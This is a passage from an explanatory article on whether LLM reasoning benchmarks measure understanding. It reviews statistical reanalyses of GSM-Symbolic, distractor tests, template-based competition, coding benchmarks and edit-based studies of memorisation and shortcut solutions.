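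Testing models one at a time can also miss a small drop that affects most of them. To look for one, the reanalysts used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly point the same way. They couldn't include all 25 models because versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail together, so they tested the largest recent instruction-tuned model from each of seven families, then repeated the test with the smallest. The two-sided p-values were 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general drop.

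### Larger numbers

Even a real drop could come from larger numbers rather than from memorised problems or missing concepts. In the toy template, the total is at least 100 and the answer at least 85, whereas in the original problem they were 62 and 14. The template therefore can't produce the original problem, only versions with larger numbers.

To see what this could do to a score, the reanalysts asked two models thousands of plain addition questions and estimated how often each model would make a mistake with numbers of a given length. They then treated the toy problem as three additions (the subtraction at the end counts as one) and compared the published ranges with smaller ones that include the original values. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chances of getting each step right were:

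| Ranges | First step | Second step | Third step | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, including the originals | 95.5% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 86.6% |
| As published | 94.9% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 82.1% |

The last column is the product of the other three. If Phi-3.5-mini always set the problem up correctly, it would still lose 4.5 points on this template through arithmetic errors. The real model lost 5.9 points over the whole benchmark.

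Those two figures are close partly by luck. The calculation covers one template, and the other 99 may have fairer ranges. It also assumes that the model adds as badly within a worked solution as it does when given a bare sum. For the other model, the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, the same change of ranges produced a drop of only 0.8 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered the problem. They say they needed somewhat wider ranges to generate enough instances, but that the numbers stayed within what the models could handle. Gemma2-9B-it got 98.9% of the equations in its solutions right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. Over three calculations, that difference would lower the score by less than 2 points, but the model's score fell by 7.9. So arithmetic probably explains a good part of the drop for some models and only a little of it for others.

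### The original team's reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They agree that their results are not significant under the reanalysts' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a question doesn't have an 82% chance of getting it right. They give the example of a pupil who can answer all ten primary school questions on a test but none of the ten secondary school questions. The pupil will score 50% every time, whereas a formula that treats each question as a coin toss predicts that the score will vary.

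They propose a different test that changes only the names, so every calculation stays the same. A true reasoner should solve every new version of a problem it originally solved, and no version of a problem it originally failed. Gemma2-9B didn't do this, and they report a similar pattern in other models.

This is stronger evidence than the spread between sets, because it rules out larger numbers as an explanation. But any slip still counts against the model, and with greedy decoding even a new name can cause one. Suppose a model understands a problem but gets 10% of its versions wrong. If it solved the original, it will still fail about 10% of the others. The researchers accept that people slip too, but believe this is extremely rare on problems this simple, especially for someone working on paper. They may be right, but they offer no measurements of people doing these problems.

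Resampling the original wording would settle it more directly. If a model solves both the original and the renamed versions in 90% of samples, the names make no difference and the failures are slips. If it solves the original every time but the renamed versions only 90% of the time, it probably relies on something in the original text.

### A model that accounts for each template

Both analyses so far compare overall scores without matching each new version to its original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models on the 100 originals and all 5,000 new versions, so they had the result for every question. They left out the four OpenAI models and one Phi model they couldn't get to run.

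They analysed each language model's answers with a mixed model, a kind of regression that allows some problems to be harder than others:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·v + u_t

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The variable v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so b measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. The term u_t is a separate intercept for template t, which is low for a hard problem and high for an easy one. The odds ratio is e^b, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the change halves the odds of a correct answer. To measure uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 templates at random with replacement, refitted the model, and repeated this 2,000 times.

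Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions:

| Model | Originals | New versions | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 |
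| Gemma-2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 |

The last column corrects for running 20 tests. The Holm–Bonferroni method, a less strict form of the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. After this correction, only Phi-2's drop is significant.

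Phi-2 is the only individual model that we can be confident did worse on the new versions. But counting only Phi-2 would be a misleading summary of the whole experiment, because 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The models all answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent, but the new versions were probably harder.

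### Why the two counts differ

The first reanalysis found that three of 25 models did worse, and the second found that eight of 20 did before correction. The results differ partly because the reanalyses used different data. The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis relied on the published averages, while Długosz and colleagues ran the models again and sometimes got very different scores. Gemma-2-2B got 24% on the original questions instead of the published 46%, and Llama-3-8B got 47.4% on the new versions instead of 74.6%. The researchers suspect that the models' files had changed since the first study, and small differences in the prompt could also matter.

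The other reason is the template intercept. Gemma-2-9B's score dropped by 7.9 points in both studies. Fisher's test on the published scores didn't find the drop significant, but the mixed model gave a p-value of 0.024 for the rerun. An ordinary comparison of the rerun's two overall scores wouldn't have found the drop significant either, since it gives a p-value of about 0.11. The mixed model can detect smaller differences because it compares each original question with new versions made from the same template. Similarly, comparing two language models question by question removes a lot of the data noise.

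Neither analysis can show that a model was unaffected. The 5,000 new versions give a precise average, but there are only 100 originals to compare it with, so generating more new versions wouldn't help much. If a model's true accuracy were 85% on problems like the originals and 80% on the new versions, the drop would be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison with 100 originals only about one time in five. The ICLR Blogposts result for the 21 other models is therefore what we would expect if many of them had lost a few points.

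The intervals in the second reanalysis support the same conclusion. Gemma-2-27B-it scored 90.0% on the originals and 87.6% on the new versions, with an estimated odds ratio of 0.58 and a 95% interval from 0.14 to 1.81. If the model has a 90% chance of solving an original problem, that interval corresponds to a chance of between 56% and 94% on the new versions. The study therefore hasn't shown whether this model can handle new numbers.

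### Separating the numbers from the change

Długosz and colleagues also checked whether larger numbers were a problem throughout the benchmark or only in the toy template. They compared the whole numbers in the text of the originals with those in the new versions, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They found D = 0.12, so at some cut-off, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). This result contradicts the original team's statement that the range had not increased significantly.

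They then gave each question a score for how large its numbers were, by taking the base-10 logarithm of every whole number in the text and adding the results. The original toy problem scores 5.1:

log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 ≈ 5.1

Valeria's version, with 71, 47, 30 and 238, scores 7.4. When the researchers added this score to the mixed model, they estimated that each extra point multiplied Phi-3.5-mini's odds of success by 0.74, so the increase from 5.1 to 7.4 would roughly halve its odds.

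With the original prompt, larger numbers significantly lowered the performance of four of the eight models in the table. Once the mixed model included number size, the effect of changing the problem was no longer significant for Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. It remained significant for Phi-2, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mathstral, but after correction it was significant only for Phi-2.

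Larger numbers may explain only part of the drop in the first four models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size seems to account for about half of the effect on the log scale. For Gemma-2B, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so the estimated effect hardly changed, but it became uncertain enough to lose statistical significance.

Models' trouble with large numbers may not be only arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues cite work by Shrestha and colleagues in which larger numbers often made models' reasoning worse even when a computer did the calculating. One answer to the problem about Valeria's toys contains both an arithmetic error and a reasoning error. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, which a calculator would have prevented. It then reversed a subtraction, which a calculator would not have fixed. It subtracted 238 from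 158, got −80, and wrote that the problem must contain a mistake.

### Four other prompts

To find out why the eight models did worse, Długosz and colleagues tested them again with four different prompts. The questions stayed the same, but the eight solved examples changed:

- **Simple text:** the same solutions in different words, without "Let's think step by step".
- **Structured text:** solutions under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution".
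- **Simple code:** a short Python function for each problem, so that a computer does the arithmetic.
- **Structured code:** a Python function with the same three parts as the structured text.

For five of the eight models, none of the four prompts produced a significant gap between the original questions and the new versions. Gemma-2B still had a significant gap with the simple text prompt, Phi-2 with both text prompts, and Phi-3.5-mini with the simple code prompt, though only barely (p = 0.0495).

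Phi-2 gives the clearest result. With the original prompt, it solved 60.0% of the originals and 39.7% of the new versions. With simple code, it solved 63.0% and 66.6%. The 20-point gap disappeared because the model did far better on the new versions, and the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. With the original prompt, it seems to have used the right operations but got the arithmetic wrong. Blank answers may account for part of the original gap, since Phi-2 left many questions blank only with that prompt. But the gap was still 17 points with structured text, so blank answers can't explain all of it.

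The researchers' other explanations are more speculative, as they acknowledge. They think Gemma-2B has trouble tracking which number belongs to which object, because its gap disappeared when the examples listed the quantities first. Its score on the new versions rose from 10.9% with simple text to 14.5% with structured text. But its score on the originals fell by nine questions, from 21% to 12%, which would be strange if the layout helped.

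For Llama-3-8B, they suggest that the model couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time. It got 55% of the originals right with the original prompt, 21% with simple text and 16% with structured text, and many of its answers were empty. The format clearly caused difficulties, so we can learn little from the lack of a gap under those prompts, because a model that leaves most questions blank has little room to do worse on the new ones.

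They think Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral most likely reproduce patterns from their training data, because the models' gap appeared only with the original prompt and the size of the numbers had little effect on them. This explanation is the closest to that of Mirzadeh and colleagues, but the evidence for it is weak. With simple text, Gemma-2-9B still did 5.5 points worse on the new versions. That drop isn't statistically significant, but it also isn't clearly different from the 7.9 points the model lost with the original prompt.

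More generally, we should expect the gaps to shrink in a second round because the researchers chose these eight models for their significant gaps in the first, and luck will have contributed to some of those gaps. The experiment does show, however, that a 7-point drop can have different causes in different models.

### GSM-NoOp

The largest drops came from adding distractors. Mirzadeh and colleagues called this version GSM-NoOp because the added statement requires no operation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and the much weaker Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

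GPT-4o's score, which had barely changed with new names and numbers, fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The strongest model in the study, o1-preview, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. When the ICLR Blogposts reanalysis repeated its tests on these questions, every model did significantly worse than on the originals. Because every model's score fell, the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.016 for both groups of seven models, the lowest possible for a group of that size. The reanalysts called these the most interesting results in the study.

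Larger numbers can't explain a 30-point drop in a model that handled the same kind of numbers well without the distractor. The model doesn't seem to lack the mathematics either. In the kiwi problem, both models correctly doubled 44 and added the three days, but they wrongly left the small kiwis out of the total.

Mirzadeh and colleagues think models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. They put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the distractor, in the prompt, which should have shown the models which steps to take. This made little difference to most models, though some weaker ones improved a lot. When the prompt instead contained solved examples of other problems with distractors, Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

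The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis points out that this result is odd, because a model that works by matching patterns should do well when the prompt contains eight copies of the right pattern. It suggests a simpler check, telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. If the score recovers, the model could identify the relevant statements but had treated all of them as meant to be used.

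### When is a detail irrelevant?

That assumption isn't unreasonable. People who write school problems seldom mention facts for no reason, and a reader told that five kiwis were small may wonder why. Some of the published examples are clearer than others. One gives today's prices for the school supplies Liam buys and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The task is to find what he should pay now, so o1-preview was plainly wrong to take off 10%. In another, the task is to find how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, since giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. They misread the question, but the word "if" suggests that what follows should be used.

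In an independent replication in March 2026, researchers tried to measure how much this matters. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o available when the original study came out. The original team had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, using the three published examples as a guide. They then removed faulty output, which left 945 questions. Accuracy on these questions fell about as much as in the original study.

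They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each of the 945 distractors was truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It accepted only 117 as truly irrelevant. One of these mentions a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. One rejected distractor is a note that officials later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. On the 117 questions with accepted distractors, the models scored between 0 and 2 points lower than without a distractor, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

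For clearly irrelevant details, this rules out a drop close to GPT-4o's original 32 points. But with 117 questions, a score around 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. The questions also share templates, so the effective sample is smaller than 117.

The filter itself is harder to evaluate. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the distractors, while a second audit, by Claude Opus, accepted 36%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the two models apparently applied different standards for what counts as irrelevant. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, so the result doesn't depend on which model is right.

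A more serious worry is that both judges are language models. A detail that leads one model to subtract may well be judged ambiguous by another, and the filter would then remove the questions that models find difficult. The remaining distractors could be the easiest in the set, such as the remark that four of the boys in a problem are brothers of some of the girls. The replicators see the match between ambiguity and error as evidence that models respond sensibly to unclear questions, but it could equally mean that the judges and the models being tested misread the same details.

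Access to the original questions would help resolve this, because others could then check how many have only one reasonable reading. The original team's reply to its critics deals with statistics and doesn't discuss ambiguity. Giving the same questions to people would also help. If most adults answer 190 to the kiwi problem, the models that answered 185 made a mistake that most people don't make. If many adults also leave out the small kiwis, the problem is a poor test of reasoning.

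## Changed numbers and conditions in other benchmarks

GSM-Symbolic covers school arithmetic, and many of the models it tested were small. Other researchers have changed the numbers in competition mathematics and programming questions, and some have changed the conditions so that the old solution no longer works. The scores in these studies are out of date because the newest models tested are from 2025, but the methods for telling one kind of failure from another are still useful.

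### Competition problems with new numbers

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, turned 86 problems from three American competitions (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) into templates. In one problem, two cities are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from city A at 18 miles an hour while Beth cycles towards her at 12, and they meet 27 miles from A. The template gives Alicia a speed between 10 and 20 and sets Beth's so that their speeds add up to 30. The cyclists always meet after an hour and a half, so the new versions are about as easy to calculate as the original.

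Other templates can make a problem longer or leave its answer unchanged. One problem asks for the value of 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ and so on, up to 18³ − 17³. Its template allows end points from 18 to 38, so a new version can have 19 differences to add instead of 9. GSM-Symbolic's toy problem has the same fault. Another problem asks for the angle between two lines. Its template changes the slopes, but the angle is always 45 degrees, so a model that remembers the answer will get every version right.

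Each template yields up to five instances, and Yao and colleagues score them in two ways. The "loose" score is the average over instances. The "strict" score, which they recommend, gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every instance. They argue that a model can guess a single answer, especially a simple one such as 0 or 1, but needs understanding to solve every instance.

Under the strict rule, as under Thakur and colleagues' worst-case score, a model also loses credit for ordinary slips. If it solves each of five instances independently with probability p, it gets credit with probability p⁵. For p = 0.9 this is 0.59, so the model loses credit for about four problems in ten. To earn credit 90% of the time, it would need to solve each instance about 98% of the time. The original problem needs only one correct answer, so comparing the original score with the strict score compares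 success on one attempt with success on all five.

The two scores together show how much of a fall comes from the rule. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Benchmark | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | AIME 2024 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | AMC 2023 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | AMC 2023 | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
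| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| o4-mini-high | AIME 2025 | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Light-R1 did as well on the new numbers as on the old ones, yet its strict score is 42% lower than its original score. The paper's headline figures have the same weakness. Yao and colleagues report that, on the strict score, six models with 7 billion parameters lost an average of 47.9% of their original score on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. On the loose score, they lost about 15%, 16% and 14%.

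A fairer comparison would apply the strict rule to the original problem too, by asking it five times and giving credit only if all five answers were right. If that score were as low as the strict score on the new versions, changing the numbers would have made no difference. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

The strict score helps show whether a model's failures are concentrated in a few problems or spread across many. If o4-mini-high had an 87% chance of solving each instance of every AIME 2025 problem, its strict score would be about 50%. Its actual strict score was 76.7%, so it must have solved all five instances of most problems, with its failures concentrated in the rest. A model that solved exactly four of the five instances of every problem would have a loose score of 80% and a strict score of zero.

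Some of the drops in the loose score are large enough to need another explanation. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B lost 14 points on AMC 2023, which Yao and colleagues attribute to memorised problems. The four strongest models solved every AMC original and at least 98% of the new instances, but each lost 6 or 7 points on AIME 2025. Contamination could explain this, but the new numbers could also make the problems harder, since competition setters often choose values that allow a neat solution.

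Yao and colleagues also conclude that some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training, teaches shortcuts that work only for particular numbers. The loose scores on AMC 2023 don't support this. Oat-Zero-7B, which had this training, beat Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, which didn't, by 29 points on the originals and 32 points on the new versions, so its lead carried over to new numbers. On AIME 2024, however, its lead shrank from 23 points to 14.

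### Searching for harder instances

A random draw from a template can miss the instances that give a model trouble. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) search for these instances with a method called logic-preserving difficulty scaling (*LPDS*). They apply it to 100 templates each from GSM-Symbolic, a finance benchmark and an engineering benchmark. In one GSM-Symbolic template, a cook peels 4 to 15 shrimps a minute and sautés 20 to 50 of them in 5 to 20 minutes. The task is to find how long she needs to peel and sauté 60 to 200 shrimps.

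The search goes like this:

1. Collect 200 instances of the template that the model solves correctly. For each solution, record the model's internal activity, averaged over the tokens it writes.
2. Give the model a new instance and measure how far its activity lies from those 200. The measure is D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), where h is the new solution's average activity, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activity in the correct solutions. D grows when a solution is unusual compared with the normal variation among correct ones.
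3. Change one slot at a time to produce similar instances, and add a few random ones. A cheaper estimate, based on the question alone, helps to select which of these to put to the model.
4. Keep the 16 instances with the highest D and repeat, for 15 rounds.

Mondorf and colleagues call D a measure of difficulty, but it depends on how the model responded. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong answer had a higher D than a right one 80% of the time, so a search for high values of D is partly a search for wrong answers. After six rounds, the model's accuracy on the instances the search kept was 0% for the median template. Choosing the most unusual solutions would lower accuracy even if the failures had nothing to do with the numbers.

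Accuracy over all the instances the search tried is better evidence, because it includes those the search didn't keep. The search found many more failures than random draws did. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower on the instances from the search than on the original GSM8K problems, and 9.7% lower on the same number of random instances. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the falls were 9.0% and 2.2%. Failures must therefore cluster around certain values or words, because if they were random, changing one slot of a failed instance would be no more likely to produce a failure than drawing an instance at random. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell the least, by only 2.3% on the instances from the search.

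These clusters could reflect trouble with the concept or with the arithmetic. For example, a cook who peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes needs 90/6 = 15 minutes to peel 90 shrimps and 3 × 10 = 30 minutes to sauté them, or 45 minutes in all. If she instead peels 15 a minute and sautés 45 in 19 minutes, she needs 12 + 4 × 19 = 88 minutes to prepare 180. The second version requires the same understanding of rates but harder multiplication. A model that fails only the second version has probably learned how rates work.

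Mondorf and colleagues read samples of the solutions and found both kinds of failure. Solutions with a middling D typically contained small arithmetic errors, while those with a high D often went badly wrong. This fits the idea that some values disrupt the model's reasoning as well as its calculation. But D measures distance from a correct solution, so solutions with a high D were bound to look worse. A tester could find out whether the numbers caused the failures by letting a computer do the arithmetic, as Długosz and colleagues did with their code prompts, and checking whether the model still fails on the same instances.

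A training experiment suggests that much of the problem was general rather than specific to each template. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to instances it had got wrong, then tested it on templates left out of the training. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 83.0% after training on the instances with the highest D, and to 72.9% after training on those with the lowest. Solutions to other problems are unlikely to have taught the model a missing concept for each new template, but they could have taught it to calculate more carefully or to set out its working in a way that prevents mistakes.

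The study dates from May 2026, but it tested Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4, which were well behind the strongest models of that time. The models answered with greedy decoding, so we don't know how often each would solve its "hard" instances if it sampled several answers.

### Programming questions that differ in one value

Programming questions don't require the model to do arithmetic, because it writes a program and a computer does the calculating. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, built a benchmark called Turbulence from 60 templates. One asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions, such as 1 and 8. Each template has 100 versions with different values, which the researchers call a neighbourhood.

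The researchers wrote the questions themselves and kept them offline until the experiments, so that no model could have seen them. Two experienced programmers solved one version of every question, which led the researchers to reword 10 templates and correct 10 of the tests. A program counts as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests and agrees with a reference solution on random inputs.

Honarvar and colleagues put all 6,000 questions to 22 models five times, once at each model's default temperature and once at temperature 0, which makes 1.32 million answers. They calculated three scores for each neighbourhood:

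- **Accuracy:** the share of all answers that are correct.
- **Correctness potential:** the share of questions that the model solves at least once in five attempts.
- **Consistent correctness:** the share of questions that it solves all five times.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each question. Its accuracy will be 90%, its correctness potential nearly 100% and its consistent correctness 59%. If it instead always solves 90 out of 100 questions and never solves the other 10, all three scores will be 90%. Comparing the three scores can therefore separate random slips from failures tied to particular values.

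The researchers also sorted the neighbourhoods into four groups. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model and temperature | Every answer right | Mistakes, but every question solved at least once | Some questions solved, others never | No answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, 0 | 26 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 18 | 11 | 29 | 2 |
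| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0 | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, default | 2 | 27 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0 | 20 | 2 | 26 | 12 |

Lowering the temperature to 0 made the answers more consistent but had a small or negligible effect on accuracy for all 22 models. Consistent correctness improved significantly and by a moderate amount for seven models, none of which was among the strongest. A tester who measured only consistency could mistake what was mostly a gain in predictability for a gain in programming ability.

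The results also support Joshi and colleagues' point that greedy answers can hide abilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no correct answers in 12 neighbourhoods at temperature 0, but at its default temperature it produced at least one in every neighbourhood. However, one correct answer in 500 attempts is an easy standard to meet.

Honarvar and colleagues are most interested in the neighbourhoods where a model solves some questions and never solves others. They doubt that a model that truly reasons could add up even numbers for many pairs of positions but fail for 100 and 200. The number of these neighbourhoods barely changed with temperature for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the counts at the two settings are hard to compare. At temperature 0 the five attempts are nearly identical, so a model that fails a question once will almost always fail it all five times.

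Chance can also put a neighbourhood into this group at the default temperature. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each question, it will fail a given question five times in a row with probability 1/32. Among 100 questions, it will fail about three all five times on average, and there is a 96% chance of at least one such question. At a solve rate of 80%, that chance falls to 3%. The classification is therefore convincing when a model solves nearly all its attempts, but weak when its accuracy is moderate.

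In the paper's main example, a function has to count the submatrices (rectangular blocks of a grid of numbers) that contain exactly p numbers. Llama 3.1 405B wrote five correct programs for p = 107 and five wrong ones for p = 111. One of the wrong programs counted only the numbers in a block that weren't zero. Nothing about 111 should make that mistake more likely, and the model didn't have to calculate with it. But in a neighbourhood of 100 versions, a model that solved every version half the time would, by chance, get all five programs right for about three versions and all five wrong for about three others. Asking the p = 111 question another 40 times would show whether the value matters.

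Other failures have a clearer link to the values. The researchers noticed many mistakes when a range started at 0 or when its two ends were equal or one apart. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to write a function that sums a number's divisors between 3 and 4, inclusive. Its function always returns 0, but the right answer for the number 3 is 3. The model may have treated the range as excluding its ends, which would leave it empty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write a program that returns the positive integers at positions 0 and 1 of a list. Its program treated the numbers at those positions as the ends of a range, so for the list 4, 6, 8 it returned 4, 5 and 6 instead of 4 and 6.

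A larger value can make a sound method fail. One question asks how many subsets of a given size a set has. For size 90, GPT-4o wrote a program that generated every subset and counted them, which can take more time and memory than any computer has. A standard formula gives the number directly, though both methods work for small subsets. Changing the size to 90 therefore has the effect of changing a condition, even though only a value changed. The program shows that the model understood the question but chose an impractical way to answer it.

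### When the old method stops working

A model may have learned a fixed procedure for problems that look a certain way and apply it without checking whether it fits. None of the tests above detect this shortcut. Changing the numbers won't expose it, because the procedure still gives the right answer, but changing a condition can expose it by making the procedure's answer wrong.

Here are the answers three imaginary models would give to the Natalia problem. The last column uses a version in which the 48 clips she sold in April were half as many as she sold in May.

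| What the model does | Paraphrase (correct answer 72) | 62 clips in April (correct answer 93) | Changed condition (correct answer 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the answer | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Always halves, then adds | 72 | 93 | 72 |
| Works out which month was larger | 72 | 93 | 144 |

All three models look equally stable in a paraphrase test, but the first two are stable because they ignore the text. Only changing the condition distinguishes the model that always halves from the one that has understood the relation between the months.

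*MATH-Perturb* applies this idea to some of the hardest problems in the MATH competition benchmark. Huang and colleagues wrote two edited versions of each problem, one simple and one hard. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one. They call a method a "shortcut solution" if it solves the original and the simple version but gives a wrong answer to the hard one.

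A model could score lower on the hard edits without having used the shortcut, because the edited problems are also harder to solve. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they require more advanced problem-solving, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a related study of changed numbers, notes that the hard edits make the solutions more complex. A model might drop the old method, choose a suitable new one and then make a mistake in applying it. The simple edits are a useful control for memorised answers, but not for this extra difficulty.

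Wrong answers can help show whether a model ignored the change to a problem. In the problem about ten people at a round table, the original answer is 1/12 and the answer after the hard edit is 1/36. A model that answers 1/12 to the edited version has very likely reused the old solution, while one that answers 1/18 may have counted the ordered trios and missed a factor of two. Both errors lower the score equally. To tell them apart, a tester can work out the old method's answer for every edited problem in advance and count how often it appears.

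Sampling makes this count more informative. If a model answers 1/12 in all 20 samples, it is consistently using the old method. If it answers 1/12 in six samples and 1/36 in fourteen, it can account for the new condition but doesn't do so reliably.

### Edits that should and should not matter

A model that changes its method whenever a problem looks unusual would do well on hard edits but badly on harmless ones, so a test needs both. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) included both kinds in a test based on 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. They tested GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode.

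They made up to ten successive edits of each of three kinds:

- **Deletion:** remove a tenth of the remaining text each time. The model should cope with this or ask for clarification.
- **Flip:** swap one important word, such as "max" for "min". The program should change.
- **Jargon:** replace an ordinary word with an obscure technical one. Whether the program should change is unclear.

They also ran versions in which a neutral placeholder replaced the function's descriptive name. In every case, they ran the model's program on the tests for the original problem. A pass means that the program still solves the old task. These are the pass rates:

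| Edit | Original function name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flip | 46% | 34% |

The models did respond to the changes. Flipping a single word lowered the pass rate far more than deleting large parts of the text. This is roughly what we would want, since the flip usually changes the task while the deletions mostly remove detail.

The deletion results suggest that the models often recognised the problem. Ismailov and Asanova say that 90% of the text was gone by the end, although removing a tenth of the remaining text ten times would leave about 35%. Even with 35% left, the text must often have been too incomplete to specify the task. The pass rate was lower without the function's name, which shows that the name made up for much of the loss. A human programmer could also infer a lot from a good name, so the results don't show how much of the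 models' success came from remembering LeetCode and how much from sensible guessing.

It's harder to say how often the models ignored a flip. The 46% of programs that still passed the old tests may include some whose edits left those tests valid, a possibility Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge. The 54% that failed include some that solved the new task and some that solved neither, since a broken program also fails the old tests. Between 8 and 15% of programs failed even before the edits, so the researchers' statement that 54% adapted to the flips is too strong.

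A second set of tests, written for the edited task, would settle this. If the edit changes a maximum to a minimum, a program that still returns the maximum passes the old tests and fails the new ones, which shows that the model ignored the edit. A program that passes only the new tests shows that the model adapted, and one that fails both has some other error. The tester would also have to drop any edit for which one program can pass both sets.

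The jargon edits show why someone has to check whether an edit changes the correct answer. One problem asks how many segments a text has, where a segment is an unbroken run of characters other than spaces. The edits replaced "characters" with "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes" (the smallest units of meaning in a language). Every model still split the text at the spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova treat as a return to the familiar solution. But replacing "characters" with "glyphs" leaves the segments the same, so the count doesn't change. Phonemes are units of sound, so that version hardly makes sense for written text, and splitting at the spaces is a reasonable response.

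Models that reason before answering were no better at noticing the edits. With jargon, their programs passed the old tests 4 percentage points more often than other models' programs. With flips, the difference was 1.6 points, which is not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes the reasoning models as less sensitive to flips. The researchers tested the reasoning models only with neutral function names. Each model wrote one program per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the programs that kept to the old task might have come out differently on a second attempt.

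## Experiments on models whose training data are known

Most of the researchers discussed so far had to guess what their models had memorized. Researchers who train a model themselves know which questions it has seen, how often and in what words. They can then reword those questions or resample the answers and check whether either test detects memorization.

### Both tests on a known memoriser

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained language models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch. They mixed the 5,000 test problems of the MATH benchmark, with their solutions, into the training text, and trained a separate model for each number of copies, from 0 to 3,162.

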